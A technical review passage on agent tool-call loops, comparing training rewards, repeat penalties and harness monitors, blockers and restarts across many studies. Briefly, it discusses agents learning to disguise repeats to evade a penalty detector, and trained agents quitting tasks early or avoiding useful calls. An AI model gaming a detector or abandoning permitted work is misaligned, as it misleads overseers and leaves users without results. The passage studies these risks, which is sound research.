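The training environments in Agent-Reflex include some of the failures an agent needs to learn when to stop retrying. Dong and colleagues collected 24,510 real error messages from agents' tool calls, including timeouts and service errors, and sorted them into eight groups. They then built 557 simulated services and replaced a random 20% of the tools' replies with errors of these kinds. An injected error usually clears when the agent repeats the call, while a call that is actually wrong keeps failing. An agent trained on both can learn to treat repeated failures as evidence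 that the call itself is wrong.

Dong and colleagues, however, describe replacing the tool's reply rather than preventing the call. A call that changes a database could therefore take effect and still return an error, as can happen with a real timeout. If the program that scores the run penalises duplicates, such cases could teach the agent to check whether a call took effect before retrying it.

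Agent-Reflex also trains on corrections from a simulated user and on advice drawn from the runs of nine models, so we can't tell from its results how much the retry examples helped. On customer-service tasks with faulty tool replies, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 14.1 to 38.4. On the same tasks without faults, the score rose from 26.2 to 62.1. With faulty replies, the trained agent kept 62% of its fault-free score and the untrained one kept 54%, so most of the gain came from the agent getting better overall, and a smaller part from it handling errors better.

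## Does reinforcement learning remove loops or create them?

DeLoop learns from a fixed set of examples, whereas reinforcement learning scores new attempts the agent makes during training. In the experiments that counted repeated calls, agents made fewer of them after reinforcement learning. Other experiments found that it can make an agent's reasoning repetitive, but did not count repeated calls. The effect depends largely on what the reward covers and whether it applies to single steps or only to the whole run.

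### One reward for a whole run

The simplest reward is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. A run of 30 calls then gets a single number, so the reward doesn't show which calls helped. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), a report on training a 35-billion-parameter agent, points out that the effects of a wrong early call may not appear until many turns later.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models, gets more out of such rewards by comparing several runs of the same task. If run i earns the reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

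Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes everything the model wrote in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The table shows the advantages for a group of four runs.

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

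Suppose the successful agent in the first group made two pointless searches before it marked the server. Training makes those searches more likely too, because they were part of a successful run. This should correct itself over enough runs, since pointless searches are more common in failed runs, but the correction is slow.

In the second group every run failed, so every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from the comparison, even if one run looped 20 times and another nearly solved the task. Such groups are common on hard tasks. If the agent has a 5% chance of success, all eight runs in a group will fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Agents also loop most on hard tasks, so this method often provides no training signal where loops are most frequent.

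In CodeGym, Chen and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for each action that matched a known correct one, rather than for task success, because a success reward arrives only once per run. The rewards differed within only 2.7% of the groups of sampled actions, and the loop rate fell only from 57.3% to 52.7%. Giving partial credit and sampling more varied actions raised that share to 20.5% and lowered the loop rate to 32.7%. It remains unknown how rewarding only task success would affect loops in CodeGym.

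### When training makes reasoning repetitive

The main evidence that reinforcement learning creates repetition comes from *RAGEN*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025). They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three small games: a bandit game, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. Performance often improved and then collapsed in the small games, but it kept improving in WebShop.

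Early in training on the bandit game, the model reasoned about the options in varied ways, but later it gave nearly the same response every time. Wang, Wang and colleagues call this the "Echo Trap" and suggest that training reinforced wording that happened to earn rewards instead of encouraging the model to explore alternatives.

The model wrote the same thing in one run after another, which differs from looping, where an agent repeats a call within a run. The bandit game lasts only one turn, so the agent could not loop there.

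They identified three warning signs:

- The spread of rewards within a group shrinks. In one Frozen Lake run it dropped sharply at step 40 of training, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.
- The model's uncertainty about its next token changes erratically instead of declining steadily.
- The updates to the model's weights suddenly become very large, after which the model seldom recovers.

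The first sign, a drop in the spread of rewards, is ambiguous because rewards also become more alike when an agent has mastered a task. The Frozen Lake agent was performing almost perfectly when the spread dropped. In Sokoban, the spread and the average reward fell together around step 10, so there was no early warning.

The proposed remedy, StarPO-S, ranks tasks by how much the rewards vary between runs and by default trains only on the top quarter. This drops tasks on which every run fails or every run succeeds. In Frozen Lake, dropping the least varied quarter of the data delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and dropping half prevented it throughout the experiment. Those results used PPO, an older method that trains a second model to estimate how well a run is going. Dropping data helped less with GRPO.

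*RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), explains why groups without a signal can do harm. Besides the reward, training usually includes a term that keeps the model close to its original version and another that encourages varied output. Both terms apply to every group, so when a group's rewards are all alike, only these terms influence the model. Neither depends on whether the model's reasoning fits the task.

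The result is what they call template collapse, in which the model writes varied reasoning that would suit almost any input. The usual measure of variety misses it. If X is the input and Z the reasoning, then

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

where H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, H(Z | X) is its variety for a given input, and I(X; Z) is how much it depends on the input. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls towards zero. To detect this, Wang, Gui and colleagues take a piece of reasoning and check which input in the batch makes it most probable. With 64 inputs, a model whose reasoning ignores the input would match the right one only 1.6% of the time. Across training runs, a measure of this dependence had a correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the usual measures of variety.

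Training only on tasks with varied rewards raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average success rate on four tasks from 67.6% to 74.5% with PPO and from 67.5% to 71.2% with GRPO. Most of the gain came from Sokoban. In a version of Frozen Lake where moves had mostly random effects, the advantage disappeared because the rewards varied through luck.

Template collapse could plausibly cause loops. The input X includes the agent's earlier calls and their results, and an agent whose reasoning doesn't depend on them has little to stop it from repeating a call. But neither paper tested this. They measured success, rewards and properties of the reasoning. Their largest trained text-only model had 7 billion parameters.

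### Fewer repeated calls in robot simulations

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning removes repeats comes from *RoboHarness-RL* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026). Their agent, running on Qwen3.5-9B, controls a simulated robot by calling tools that locate objects, measure distances and move the arm. They first trained it to imitate successful runs by GPT-6 Astra, then trained it further with GRPO on the RoboTwin 2.0 and LIBERO-Pro benchmarks.

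A call counted as a wasted repeat if it was identical to the one just before it and could not produce anything new. Examples are measuring again when nothing has moved, or retrying a move the harness has rejected. The table compares the agent before and after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | RoboTwin, plain scenes | RoboTwin, varied scenes | LIBERO-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted repeats | 10.4% → 2.8% | 10.9% → 2.5% | 9.1% → 5.7% |
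| All identical consecutive calls | 12.3% → 3.0% | 12.4% → 2.7% | 12.8% → 7.5% |
| Tasks solved | 31.2% → 44.0% | 26.4% → 38.0% | 57.8% → 73.3% |
| Tasks solved after an action failed | 23.4% → 33.8% | 18.7% → 30.6% | 42.5% → 57.5% |

The last row suggests that the agent learned to recover as well as to stop repeating itself. In one case, the harness rejected a calculation because its arguments were invalid. The imitation-trained agent resubmitted nearly the same expression until it ran out of calls, while the further-trained agent rewrote the expression and finished the task.

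The reward for success may not have caused the drop in repeats. Li, Liu and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for each invalid call and another for querying too long without moving the robot. An agent that keeps resending an invalid call incurs the first penalty every time. Higher success could also lower the repeat rate by itself, since failed runs usually continue until the calls run out, which leaves more room for repetition. But even on tasks that both versions solved, the trained agent used about a third fewer calls on RoboTwin and about a tenth fewer on LIBERO-Pro.

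Li, Liu and colleagues sampled solved tasks less often and dropped tasks on which every run had failed in two groups, to avoid wasting runs on groups without a signal. Over the last ten rounds on LIBERO-Pro, this schedule raised success from 69.0% to 73.3%, compared with 69.5% when they sampled all tasks equally. Part of the benefit came from giving harder tasks more runs, but the agent gets no further practice on tasks it never solves.

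### A penalty for each repeat

A reward can also target loops directly. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO in CodeGym and penalised loops detected by their exact-repeat rule, either at each looping action or through one reward for the whole run.

| Training | Loop rate | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| One loop-based reward per run | 47.3% | 25.3% | 13.5 |
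| Penalty at each looping action | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| The same, with tasks from other environments added | 18.3% | 28.3% | 7.1 |

Both versions use the same rule, so the gap between 47.3% and 15.0% is good evidence that the penalty's position in the run matters. The effect also held when the agent saw more or less of its history than in training. With the full history, the loop rate fell from 29.0% to 13.7%. When the harness dropped old messages without summarising them, the loop rate fell from 65.3% to 24.7%, and success rose from 18.0% to 25.7%.

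However, like DeLoop's preference training, the penalty also made the agent end the task more often. In the same test at 250 loop points, the agent repeated the call in only 5.6% of cases, but it ended the task in 26.0%, up from 3.6% before training. It took the action that had originally broken the loop in 18.8% of cases, slightly less than the 20.8% before training.

Like DeLoop's loss, this reward doesn't discourage stopping too early. The robot agent had to complete tasks to earn a reward, which may be why it got better at recovering. The obvious next experiment in CodeGym would be to combine a reward for success with a penalty at each repeat.

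### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Training can also find wasted steps without any rule about repetition. GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, looks for states that occur more than once across the runs of a task, or within a single run. It then compares the actions the agent took from each of them. As *State2State* (2026) summarises it, the advantage of an action is

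A = Aᴱ + ω Aˢ

where Aᴱ is the advantage of the whole run, Aˢ compares the action with others taken from the same state, and ω sets the weight of that comparison.

Loops suit this method because a call that changes nothing leaves the agent in the same state, which provides another case to compare. Suppose two agents in the server puzzle have both found the unmarked server at 3,0. The first searches twice more before marking it, and the second marks it immediately. Both then need four more steps to solve the puzzle. Their rewards are equal, so comparing whole runs shows no difference.

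GiGPO gives less weight to later rewards. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9, the four actions taken from this state compare as follows.

| Action | Delayed reward | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| First agent searches again | 0.9⁶ = 0.53 | −0.08 |
| First agent searches a third time | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 | −0.02 |
| First agent marks the server | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 | +0.05 |
| Second agent marks the server | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 | +0.05 |

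The comparison identifies the two pointless searches without extra runs. It should also be fairer to retries than a fixed penalty, since a retry that tends to help will score well.

GiGPO still needs some runs to succeed, because otherwise all the delayed rewards are zero. It also needs to recognise when two states are the same, and according to *TAPO* (2026), it does this by grouping steps whose observations are identical. Two steps can show the same error message even though the service has recovered in only one of them, and a timestamp can make two equivalent steps look different. Measuring how much GiGPO lowers loop rates would require counting repeated calls before and after training.

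### What should a call cost?

Many developers train agents to make fewer calls overall, which also discourages loops. *RetroAgent* (2026), which describes an agent that plans how to synthesise molecules, gives a complete plan a reward of 1, minus a penalty for excessive searching and 0.05 for each turn with a tool error. A failed run gets −1 however many errors it contains, unless the agent never made a valid call. The deductions therefore don't discourage repeated errors in failed runs, where loops are most common.

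Penalizing every call can make an agent almost stop making calls. OTC-PO, an earlier method, scores each run by comparing its number of calls with the fewest in any correct run of the group, so the standard gets stricter as the agent makes fewer calls. When Ye and colleagues reproduced the method with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the agent ended up making 0.01 calls per run. A 4-billion-parameter version kept making some calls, but on the question set HotpotQA its calls fell from 2.9 to 0.8 per question and its success rate fell from 45.2% to 30.6%.

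Their own method, CARE-PO, compares the agent with a budget that stays fixed throughout training, and charges repeated calls double. Before training, another model estimates how many calls each task needs (B) and which pieces of evidence the agent must find. The cost of a run is

u = (calls + repeated calls) / B + (share of the evidence not found)

and a correct run earns

R = 1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))

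The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so the reward for a correct run always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The constant γ sets how steeply the reward falls as the cost rises. The table gives the rewards for correct runs that found all the evidence, with a budget of five calls and γ = 1.

| Calls | Of which repeats | Cost u | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
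| 7 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.67 |

A wrong answer earns partial credit for the evidence found, but always less than a right answer, and it earns nothing if the agent made no calls. Ye and colleagues also add a successful run from the training data to every group, so that even when all the agent's own attempts fail, there is a success to compare them with.

During training, a tag in the prompt marks calls as expensive or cheap, and users can choose either setting afterwards. On GAIA, the 9-billion-parameter agent cut its calls from 8.3 per question to 3.4 with the expensive setting, and its success rate stayed at about 40%. With the cheap setting, it made 4.4 calls per question and answered 43.8% correctly. The judge model had classed 58% of the calls removed by the expensive setting as repeats and 21% as necessary.

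Losing necessary calls did more damage on four sets of questions that mostly need only two pieces of information. The 9-billion-parameter agent became less accurate on these with both settings, and its success on one set, 2Wiki, fell from 75.8% to 63.2% with the higher penalty. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter agents had no significant losses. Ye and colleagues did not train a version that penalizes repeats only once, so we can't tell how much the double penalty contributed.

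Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, reward an agent for making all the tool calls a task needs, a reward that doesn't require a known answer. Chen and colleagues report that this method, RLTR, also penalises redundant calls. RLTR improved planning by 8 to 12% over training on the whole task, but that figure doesn't isolate the penalty's effect from the rest of the reward.

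### Do penalties teach agents to avoid tools?

*Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues against applying the same tool-call penalty to every question. If only a few runs in a group are correct, they may be correct because the agent used its tools, and a strong penalty would then discourage useful calls.

Their method, EAPO, lowers the price on hard questions. The agent attempts each question 16 times, at least twice without tools. If d is the share of wrong answers, a run's reward is multiplied by

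d + (1 − d)ε

where ε is 1 for a run with no more calls than the shortest correct one and shrinks with each extra call. Take a run with enough extra calls to make ε = 0.5. If 15 of the 16 attempts are correct, the run keeps 53% of its reward. If only two are correct, it keeps 94%.

On questions that need a search, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 2.1 calls on average, compared with 2.9 after ordinary GRPO, and its answers were more accurate. On maths problems, the number of calls hardly changed. The main comparison includes no method with a uniform penalty, so it doesn't test the objection directly. Ye and colleagues' experience with OTC-PO is better evidence, because agents trained with it did stop making useful calls.

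### Justified retries and reworded repeats

A penalty for repeats may also discourage worthwhile retries. Suppose a retry has a 1/4 chance of working, as in the earlier example of a fault that may be transient. The agent gains V if the retry works and receives a penalty c if it fails with the same error. The retry is worthwhile only if V/4 is more than 3c/4, so any penalty above a third of V teaches the agent not to retry even once.

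Researchers have measured this risk for DeLoop's preference training, which made the agent skip more reasonable retries, but not for CodeGym's repeat penalty. The robot results measure it indirectly. Subtracting the wasted repeats from all identical consecutive calls leaves the repeats that could achieve something, such as pushing an object a second time. In plain RoboTwin scenes, these fell from about 1.9% of calls to 0.2%, a steeper drop than for the wasted repeats. The agent still solved more tasks, so it may have found better actions than a second push. The result provides little evidence about retries after temporary faults.

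The other risk is that an agent learns to disguise its repeats, such as by changing an irrelevant argument. Near-duplicate calls became less common after DeLoop's preference training, but Chen and colleagues did not report them for the repeat penalty. The same decrease may not occur with the penalty, because preference training uses a fixed set of examples and never rewards the agent for getting past the detector. In reinforcement learning, the detector scores new calls as the agent produces them, and if a reworded repeat escapes the penalty, training makes the agent more likely to produce it again.

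CARE-PO makes this harder because it also counts close matches as repeats. A call is a repeat only if its result matches too, so a retry that returns something new gets the same penalty as any other call, but one that meets the same temporary error gets twice the penalty.

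## Can software outside the model detect a loop and break it?

A harness can also watch for loops while the agent runs, which needs no training and works with any model. Exact repeats are easy to detect, but getting the agent to do something better afterwards is harder. The largest measured gains come from systems where a stronger model advises the agent, and that advice does more than break loops.

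### Step limits, and loops that escape them

The simplest safeguard is a limit on steps or cost. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 300 steps per task. A limit works without defining a loop, but an agent that gets stuck at step 10 can still waste the other 290.

A tighter limit saves more calls but also cuts off runs that would have succeeded. Jain and Vedam gave two models five attempts at each of seven SymPy issues, with up to 30 calls per attempt. GPT-5.6 Luna solved the issue in 29 of its 35 attempts, always within 16 calls. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved it in 24, but at least 12 of those successes took more than 16 calls, so a 16-call limit would have prevented them.

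A limit also has to cover the part of the program that loops. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that no limit covered one loop in Bisheng, an open-source project. The loop queries the model again whenever its last reply included a tool call. Each web search adds two messages to the input, and nothing counts the rounds. The code has a `break` statement, but it exits only an inner loop, so the program stops only if the model replies without a tool call.

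Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan to find such loops without running the code. It translates programs written with eight common agent frameworks into one format and traces every path that leads back to an earlier point. It then checks whether the path includes something costly, such as a model call, and whether a fixed limit covers it. In 6,549 repositories it reported 74 problems, and a manual review confirmed 68 of them (91.9%) in 47 projects. The 91.9% doesn't measure how many unbounded loops the tool missed. IAL-Scan also can't predict whether an agent will waste its steps within a properly limited loop, because that depends on what the model writes.

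### Rules for repeated calls

Most rule-based detectors count identical calls. OpenHands detects a loop after four identical calls with the same result. Fan and colleagues' harness sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing calls in a row. The detector from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, is stricter. By default, it notes a loop at two repeats, blocks the call at three and stops the run at six.

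High thresholds allow polling but miss short loops. Neither OpenHands' rule nor that of Fan and colleagues would have caught the server-counting agent, which ran its search only three times.

The detector in *Same Model, Different Harness* checks further back. In one run on a Django issue, it flagged a call the agent repeated after seven turns in which it had edited no source code. Checking for edits works only for tasks where progress means editing files.

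OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* also lets developers define, for each tool, when two calls count as the same, and exempt tools that "repeat harmlessly". A custom definition could catch some near repeats if the developer knows in advance which differences don't matter.

### Patterns across many steps

*Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a monitor that tracks the order of a coding agent's actions. It represents the run as a graph in which each distinct action is a point and each step is an arrow to the next action. An arrow back to an earlier point means that the agent has repeated an earlier action, and repeated cycles indicate a loop. LivePlan also labels each step by phase, such as finding the bug, reproducing it, editing the code or testing the fix. This lets it flag an agent that stays in one phase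 too long or submits a fix without testing it.

The monitor checks each action before the harness executes it. It blocks actions that continue a cycle or skip a phase. When an agent keeps exploring, the monitor only adds advice, since a complicated bug may require a lot of reading.

These rules can't detect a mistake that leaves the order of actions looking normal. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran LivePlan on 300 software issues. The agent failed to solve 152 of them, and in 35 of those failed runs no rule ever fired. The agent had edited the wrong code, written a faulty fix or fixed only part of the problem, so even a perfect loop detector would not have changed those runs.

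Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, learn the patterns from past runs instead of writing rules. They replace each message with a short label, usually the tool's name, and count how often each label follows another. These counts give an automaton, a set of states with probabilities for moving between them. The current state is the last label, so an agent with 20 kinds of action needs 21 states, including the starting one.

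With separate counts for failed and successful runs, a monitor can score how much a new run resembles the failures:

score = average over steps of log₂ [P(next label | state, failed runs) / P(next label | state, successful runs)]

Suppose a search follows a search 50% of the time in failed runs and 20% of the time in successful ones. Each further search then contributes log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3, to the average. Using features based on such automata, Cho and colleagues predicted failure well on some datasets. On the best one, a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful run 94% of the time.

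But the labels leave out the arguments, so ten different searches look the same as one search repeated ten times. The automaton can learn that long streaks of searches tend to end badly, but it can't detect whether the agent is repeating itself.

Another kind of detector looks for signs of a loop before it starts. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, measured the entropy of an agent's actions, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one continuation. They found that entropy drifted from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the agent began to repeat itself. Their detector uses a standard statistical test to compare recent actions with those from runs without loops. It needs the model's token probabilities, which not every provider supplies. Entropy can also be low because the right action is obvious, so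 some false alarms are likely.

### Models that read the run

A second model can judge whether the agent's reasoning makes sense. In *Wink* (2026), an observer model reads the run while the agent keeps working. If it finds a problem, such as repeated reads of the same file, the harness adds the observer's advice to the history.

Observers can misjudge a run. Liu and colleagues describe one that checked a coding agent every five steps. At step 10, the agent had just opened the code that contained the bug, but the observer concluded that the agent hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring. The observer didn't suggest writing a fix until after step 15, and by then the agent had decided to submit its work without one.

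The best interval between checks depends on how the run is going. Wang and colleagues divided 300 tasks by whether an agent had solved them without help, then ran the agent again with checks at different intervals. On the tasks it had failed, it solved 23.9% with a check every 3 steps and 14.2% with one every 15. On the tasks it had solved, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval. Some of these outcomes would have changed on a second attempt even without a monitor, but the lower success rate with less frequent checks suggests that frequent checks help struggling agents.

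Their system, Cadence, therefore adjusts the interval between checks, starting at five steps. If the observer approves the agent's next action, the harness executes it, adds advice and lengthens the interval by two steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the observer finds that the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, the harness discards the action, requests a new one and resets the interval to five.

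### Does advice help agents solve more tasks?

*Same Model, Different Harness* tests a harness that detects loops and tells the agent to try something else. The harness also shortens old tool results and handles some predictable command problems. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 72 of 169 software issues in this harness and 43 in the ordinary one.

Most of that gain probably came from shortening the tool results. Runs in the ordinary harness ended when the context window was full, and with a window of 262,144 tokens the two harnesses performed about equally well, even though the detector was still on. If the reminders had helped much by themselves, some of the gain should have remained. But the larger window may also have reduced looping, leaving fewer loops to detect, so a direct test would have to switch only the detector on and off.

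Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test with LivePlan. They used three models as agents on the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software issues. GPT-5.2-Codex advised the first two agents, and MiniMax-M3 the third. The table shows the share of issues solved.

| What the harness did | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
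| Sent a prewritten message when a rule fired | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
| Asked the stronger model for advice every five steps | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| Asked the stronger model when a rule fired (LivePlan) | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |
| Reran the task with a new plan from the stronger model (SAGE) | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |

The prewritten messages produced only about a third of LivePlan's gain. The rest depended on advice from a stronger model that had read the issue and could help with the fix. Liu and colleagues argue that an advisor helps little unless it is more capable than the agent. LivePlan's rules also cover skipped tests and premature edits, so even the gain from the prewritten messages can't be credited entirely to breaking loops.

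Cadence's results support the same conclusion. Without a monitor, a simple coding agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 17.0% of 300 issues. It solved 24.0% with prewritten messages, 26.7% with LivePlan, 34.0% with advice from GPT-5.2 every five steps and 42.3% with Cadence, which also used GPT-5.2. When GPT-5-mini was the agent, Cadence raised the share only from 48.3% to 53.0%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this agent's shorter runs gave the monitor fewer chances to help. The gain may also have been smaller because the agent and advisor were closer in ability.

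### Blocking a call does not change what the agent wants to do

A harness can refuse to execute a repeated call. Chen and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, where the harness returned the earlier result with a warning.

| Setup | Tasks in which the agent proposed a call it had already run | Loop rate among calls that ran | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blocker | 69.8% | 57.3% | 15.0 | 25.1% |
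| Blocker | 71.3% | 5.7% | 14.7 | 25.3% |
| DeLoop training | 13.6% | 6.1% | 4.7 | 25.9% |
| DeLoop training and blocker | 13.7% | 1.3% | 4.8 | 27.7% |

The blocker stopped most repeats from running, but the agent kept proposing them. Chen and colleagues also report a loop rate of 46.7% for the blocker, counting refused calls. The agent still wrote those calls in full, so it used slightly more tokens per task than without the blocker (24,900 against 23,900). Gumaan's decoder-level ban on repeating failed calls had a similar result, with fewer exact repeats but no more tasks solved.

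Blocking is still useful when a repeated call could do damage, such as placing a second order. But the harness has to block a call before it runs, when there is no sure way to tell whether the result would be new. In the server puzzle, a blocker would stop the search even after the agent had marked the server at 3,0, and the old result would mislead the agent about the current state of the grid.

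Refusing an action seems to work better when the agent also gets specific advice. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a version of Cadence that discarded the agent's action at every check solved 38.0% of issues, and one that only gave advice solved 35.0%. When the observer chose between the two responses, Cadence solved 42.3%.

### Changing the sampling or starting again

A harness can also make the agent's next action less predictable. Duan and colleagues raised the sampling temperature when entropy indicated that a loop was coming. This lowered the loop rate from 26.7% to 22.9% for Klear-8B-SFT and from 13.7% to 8.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Summarising the history instead lowered the rates to 24.5% and 9.6%, and preserved accuracy better for strong models.

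Summaries had the opposite effect on Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, perhaps because the harness there summarised even when the agent was doing well, whereas here the summary was a response to signs of trouble.

Restarting the task is riskier because it discards good work along with bad. In SAGE, the last row in the LivePlan table, a stronger model reads a finished run without being given the outcome and writes a new plan. The agent then starts again with that plan. This helped one of the three agents and hurt the other two. In one case, the plan called for editing a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first ten steps looking for that file and never wrote a fix, although it had solved the same issue without the plan.

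Jain and Vedam used their 30-call runs to calculate the effect of abandoning every unfinished attempt at call 16 and starting again with the remaining 14 calls. Luna's success rate would have risen by 2.3 percentage points, while DeepSeek's would have dropped from 68.6% to 26.3%. Luna's gain disappeared when they added 12 more tasks.

Restarting a run that has already ended is safer than interrupting one that is still going. On four hard issues, a single attempt with up to 60 calls succeeded 5% of the time. Jain and Vedam estimate that the success rate would have been 9% if the harness had used the leftover calls for a new attempt whenever a run ended in repeated invalid calls. Restarting after 30 calls, whether or not the run had ended, gave the same 9%, so the interruptions added no benefit. In their separate trial, starting a fresh conversation but keeping the old edits did not help either.

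### Stopping early or handing over

The harness can save money by stopping runs that are unlikely to succeed. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked the agent's own model after every step whether to stop. They tested four open models in simulated environments. The rows below show the range of results.

| Model and environment | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
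| Mistral-24B, ALFWorld | 58.2% → 57.5% | 25.9 → 20.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ALFWorld | 76.1% → 70.2% | 19.0 → 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ScienceWorld | 34.4% → 27.8% | 31.4 → 17.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BabyAI | 41.1% → 16.1% | 27.1 → 6.6 |
| Mistral-24B, ScienceWorld | 15.6% → 3.3% | 36.9 → 9.5 |

Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor, which fits the first row but not the last two. Some models gave up more readily than others. Requiring both the agent and the separate check to agree on stopping usually kept success rates higher but saved fewer steps.

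A stronger model can use the steps saved by stopping early. Lu and colleagues report that having a stronger agent take over after an early exit improved results without increasing the total number of steps. In OpenRouter's more limited version, a stronger model takes one turn when the detector finds a loop, and then the cheaper model resumes. Developers can cap how often this happens in a conversation.

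A human is the better choice when the agent needs something no model can supply, such as an access token or a decision about what the user wants. None of these experiments measured how often asking a human would have resolved a loop.

### Why detection scores mislead

A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, means little without the base rate of failure. The agent that solved 17% of issues without a monitor failed on the other 83%, so a monitor that flagged every run would have had 83% precision without detecting anything. Cho and colleagues' monitor was better at ranking failing runs above successful ones than a monitor that flags every run, but this is a weak test because a monitor that treats all runs alike can't rank them.

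A monitor can also appear to work because it stops the behaviour it looks for, even if the agent solves no more tasks. *Wink* counts a recovery when the particular misbehaviour doesn't happen again, whether or not the agent completes the task. The CodeGym blocker would score very well on a similar measure because it cut executed loops by nine tenths, although the number of tasks solved hardly changed.

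Jain and Vedam propose judging a monitor by what happens after its alarms. Suppose that a run is still going and would succeed with probability q if left alone. If the harness restarts the task with the remaining steps, the new attempt succeeds with probability p. The monitor flags a share τ of the runs that would fail and a share φ of those that would succeed. Restarting every flagged run then changes the success rate by

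G = (1 − q)τp − qφ(1 − p)

The first term counts runs that would have failed but succeed after the restart, and the second counts runs that would have succeeded but fail after it. The formula assumes that the new attempt is independent of the old one and that the monitor adds no overhead.

With q = 0.5, τ = 0.9 and φ = 0.1, the monitor classifies 90% of runs correctly, but the effect of restarting depends on how often a new attempt succeeds. Restarting lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if a new attempt never succeeds, and raises it by 35 points if a new attempt succeeds 80% of the time.

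Setting G to zero shows when a restart is worthwhile:

p > qφ / [(1 − q)τ + qφ]

The right-hand side is the share of flagged runs that would have succeeded, which equals one minus the monitor's precision. Precision is therefore useful only when compared with the chance that a new attempt will work.

### Saved steps against interrupted good runs

The same reasoning applies when the harness stops flagged runs without restarting them. In an example with 100 runs that have reached step 20 of a possible 50, the runs that will fail use all 30 remaining steps, and those that will succeed need 10 more. A monitor flags 60% of the failing runs and 10% of the successful ones. The table compares a weak agent, which would complete 20 of the runs, with a strong one, which would complete 80.

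| Result of using the monitor | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs flagged | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Good runs flagged | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Accuracy | 66% | 84% |
| Precision | 96% | 60% |
| Steps saved by stopping flagged runs | 1,460 | 440 |
| Steps saved per good run lost | 730 | 55 |
| Chance of success a restart needs to break even | 4% | 40% |

The monitor is more accurate with the strong agent but much less useful for stopping runs. At five cents a step, stopping flagged runs saves $36.50 for every run that would have succeeded with the weak agent, but only $2.75 with the strong one. If a completed task is worth $10, the harness should stop the weak agent's flagged runs and let the strong agent's continue. A monitor that saves money now may therefore lose money when the developer switches to a better model.

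Restarting could still make sense for both agents, depending on p. If p were 10% for the weak agent, restarting its 50 flagged runs would complete 5 tasks, for a net gain of 3. But flagged runs are often on hard tasks, where a new attempt is likely to fail too. In one group of hard issues, all 25 of Luna's attempts were still unfinished at call 16, so none had succeeded within the 14 calls that a restart would have left. Based on those runs, restarting would have gained nothing, even if the monitor had correctly predicted which attempts would fail.

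Some runs also look the same but need opposite responses. An agent may always need 17 calls on one task, while on another it may either succeed on the first call or never succeed. After 16 calls without success, the harness should let the first run continue and restart the second. A monitor that detects only whether a run has finished can't distinguish the two, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

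Developers would need many runs to learn which response is better for a particular task. Jain and Vedam compared continuing with restarting at six points in each task, using five attempts per task and model. None of the 103 comparisons with a run still in progress was conclusive under their cautious statistical test. Under that test, showing that an action succeeds less than 10% of the time takes 42 failures in a row, or 90 when testing as many comparisons at once as they did. They suggest comparing an existing monitor on new tasks with leaving every run alone and with intervening at a fixed step, counting the monitoring against the same budget.

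## What harm can a stuck or runaway agent do?

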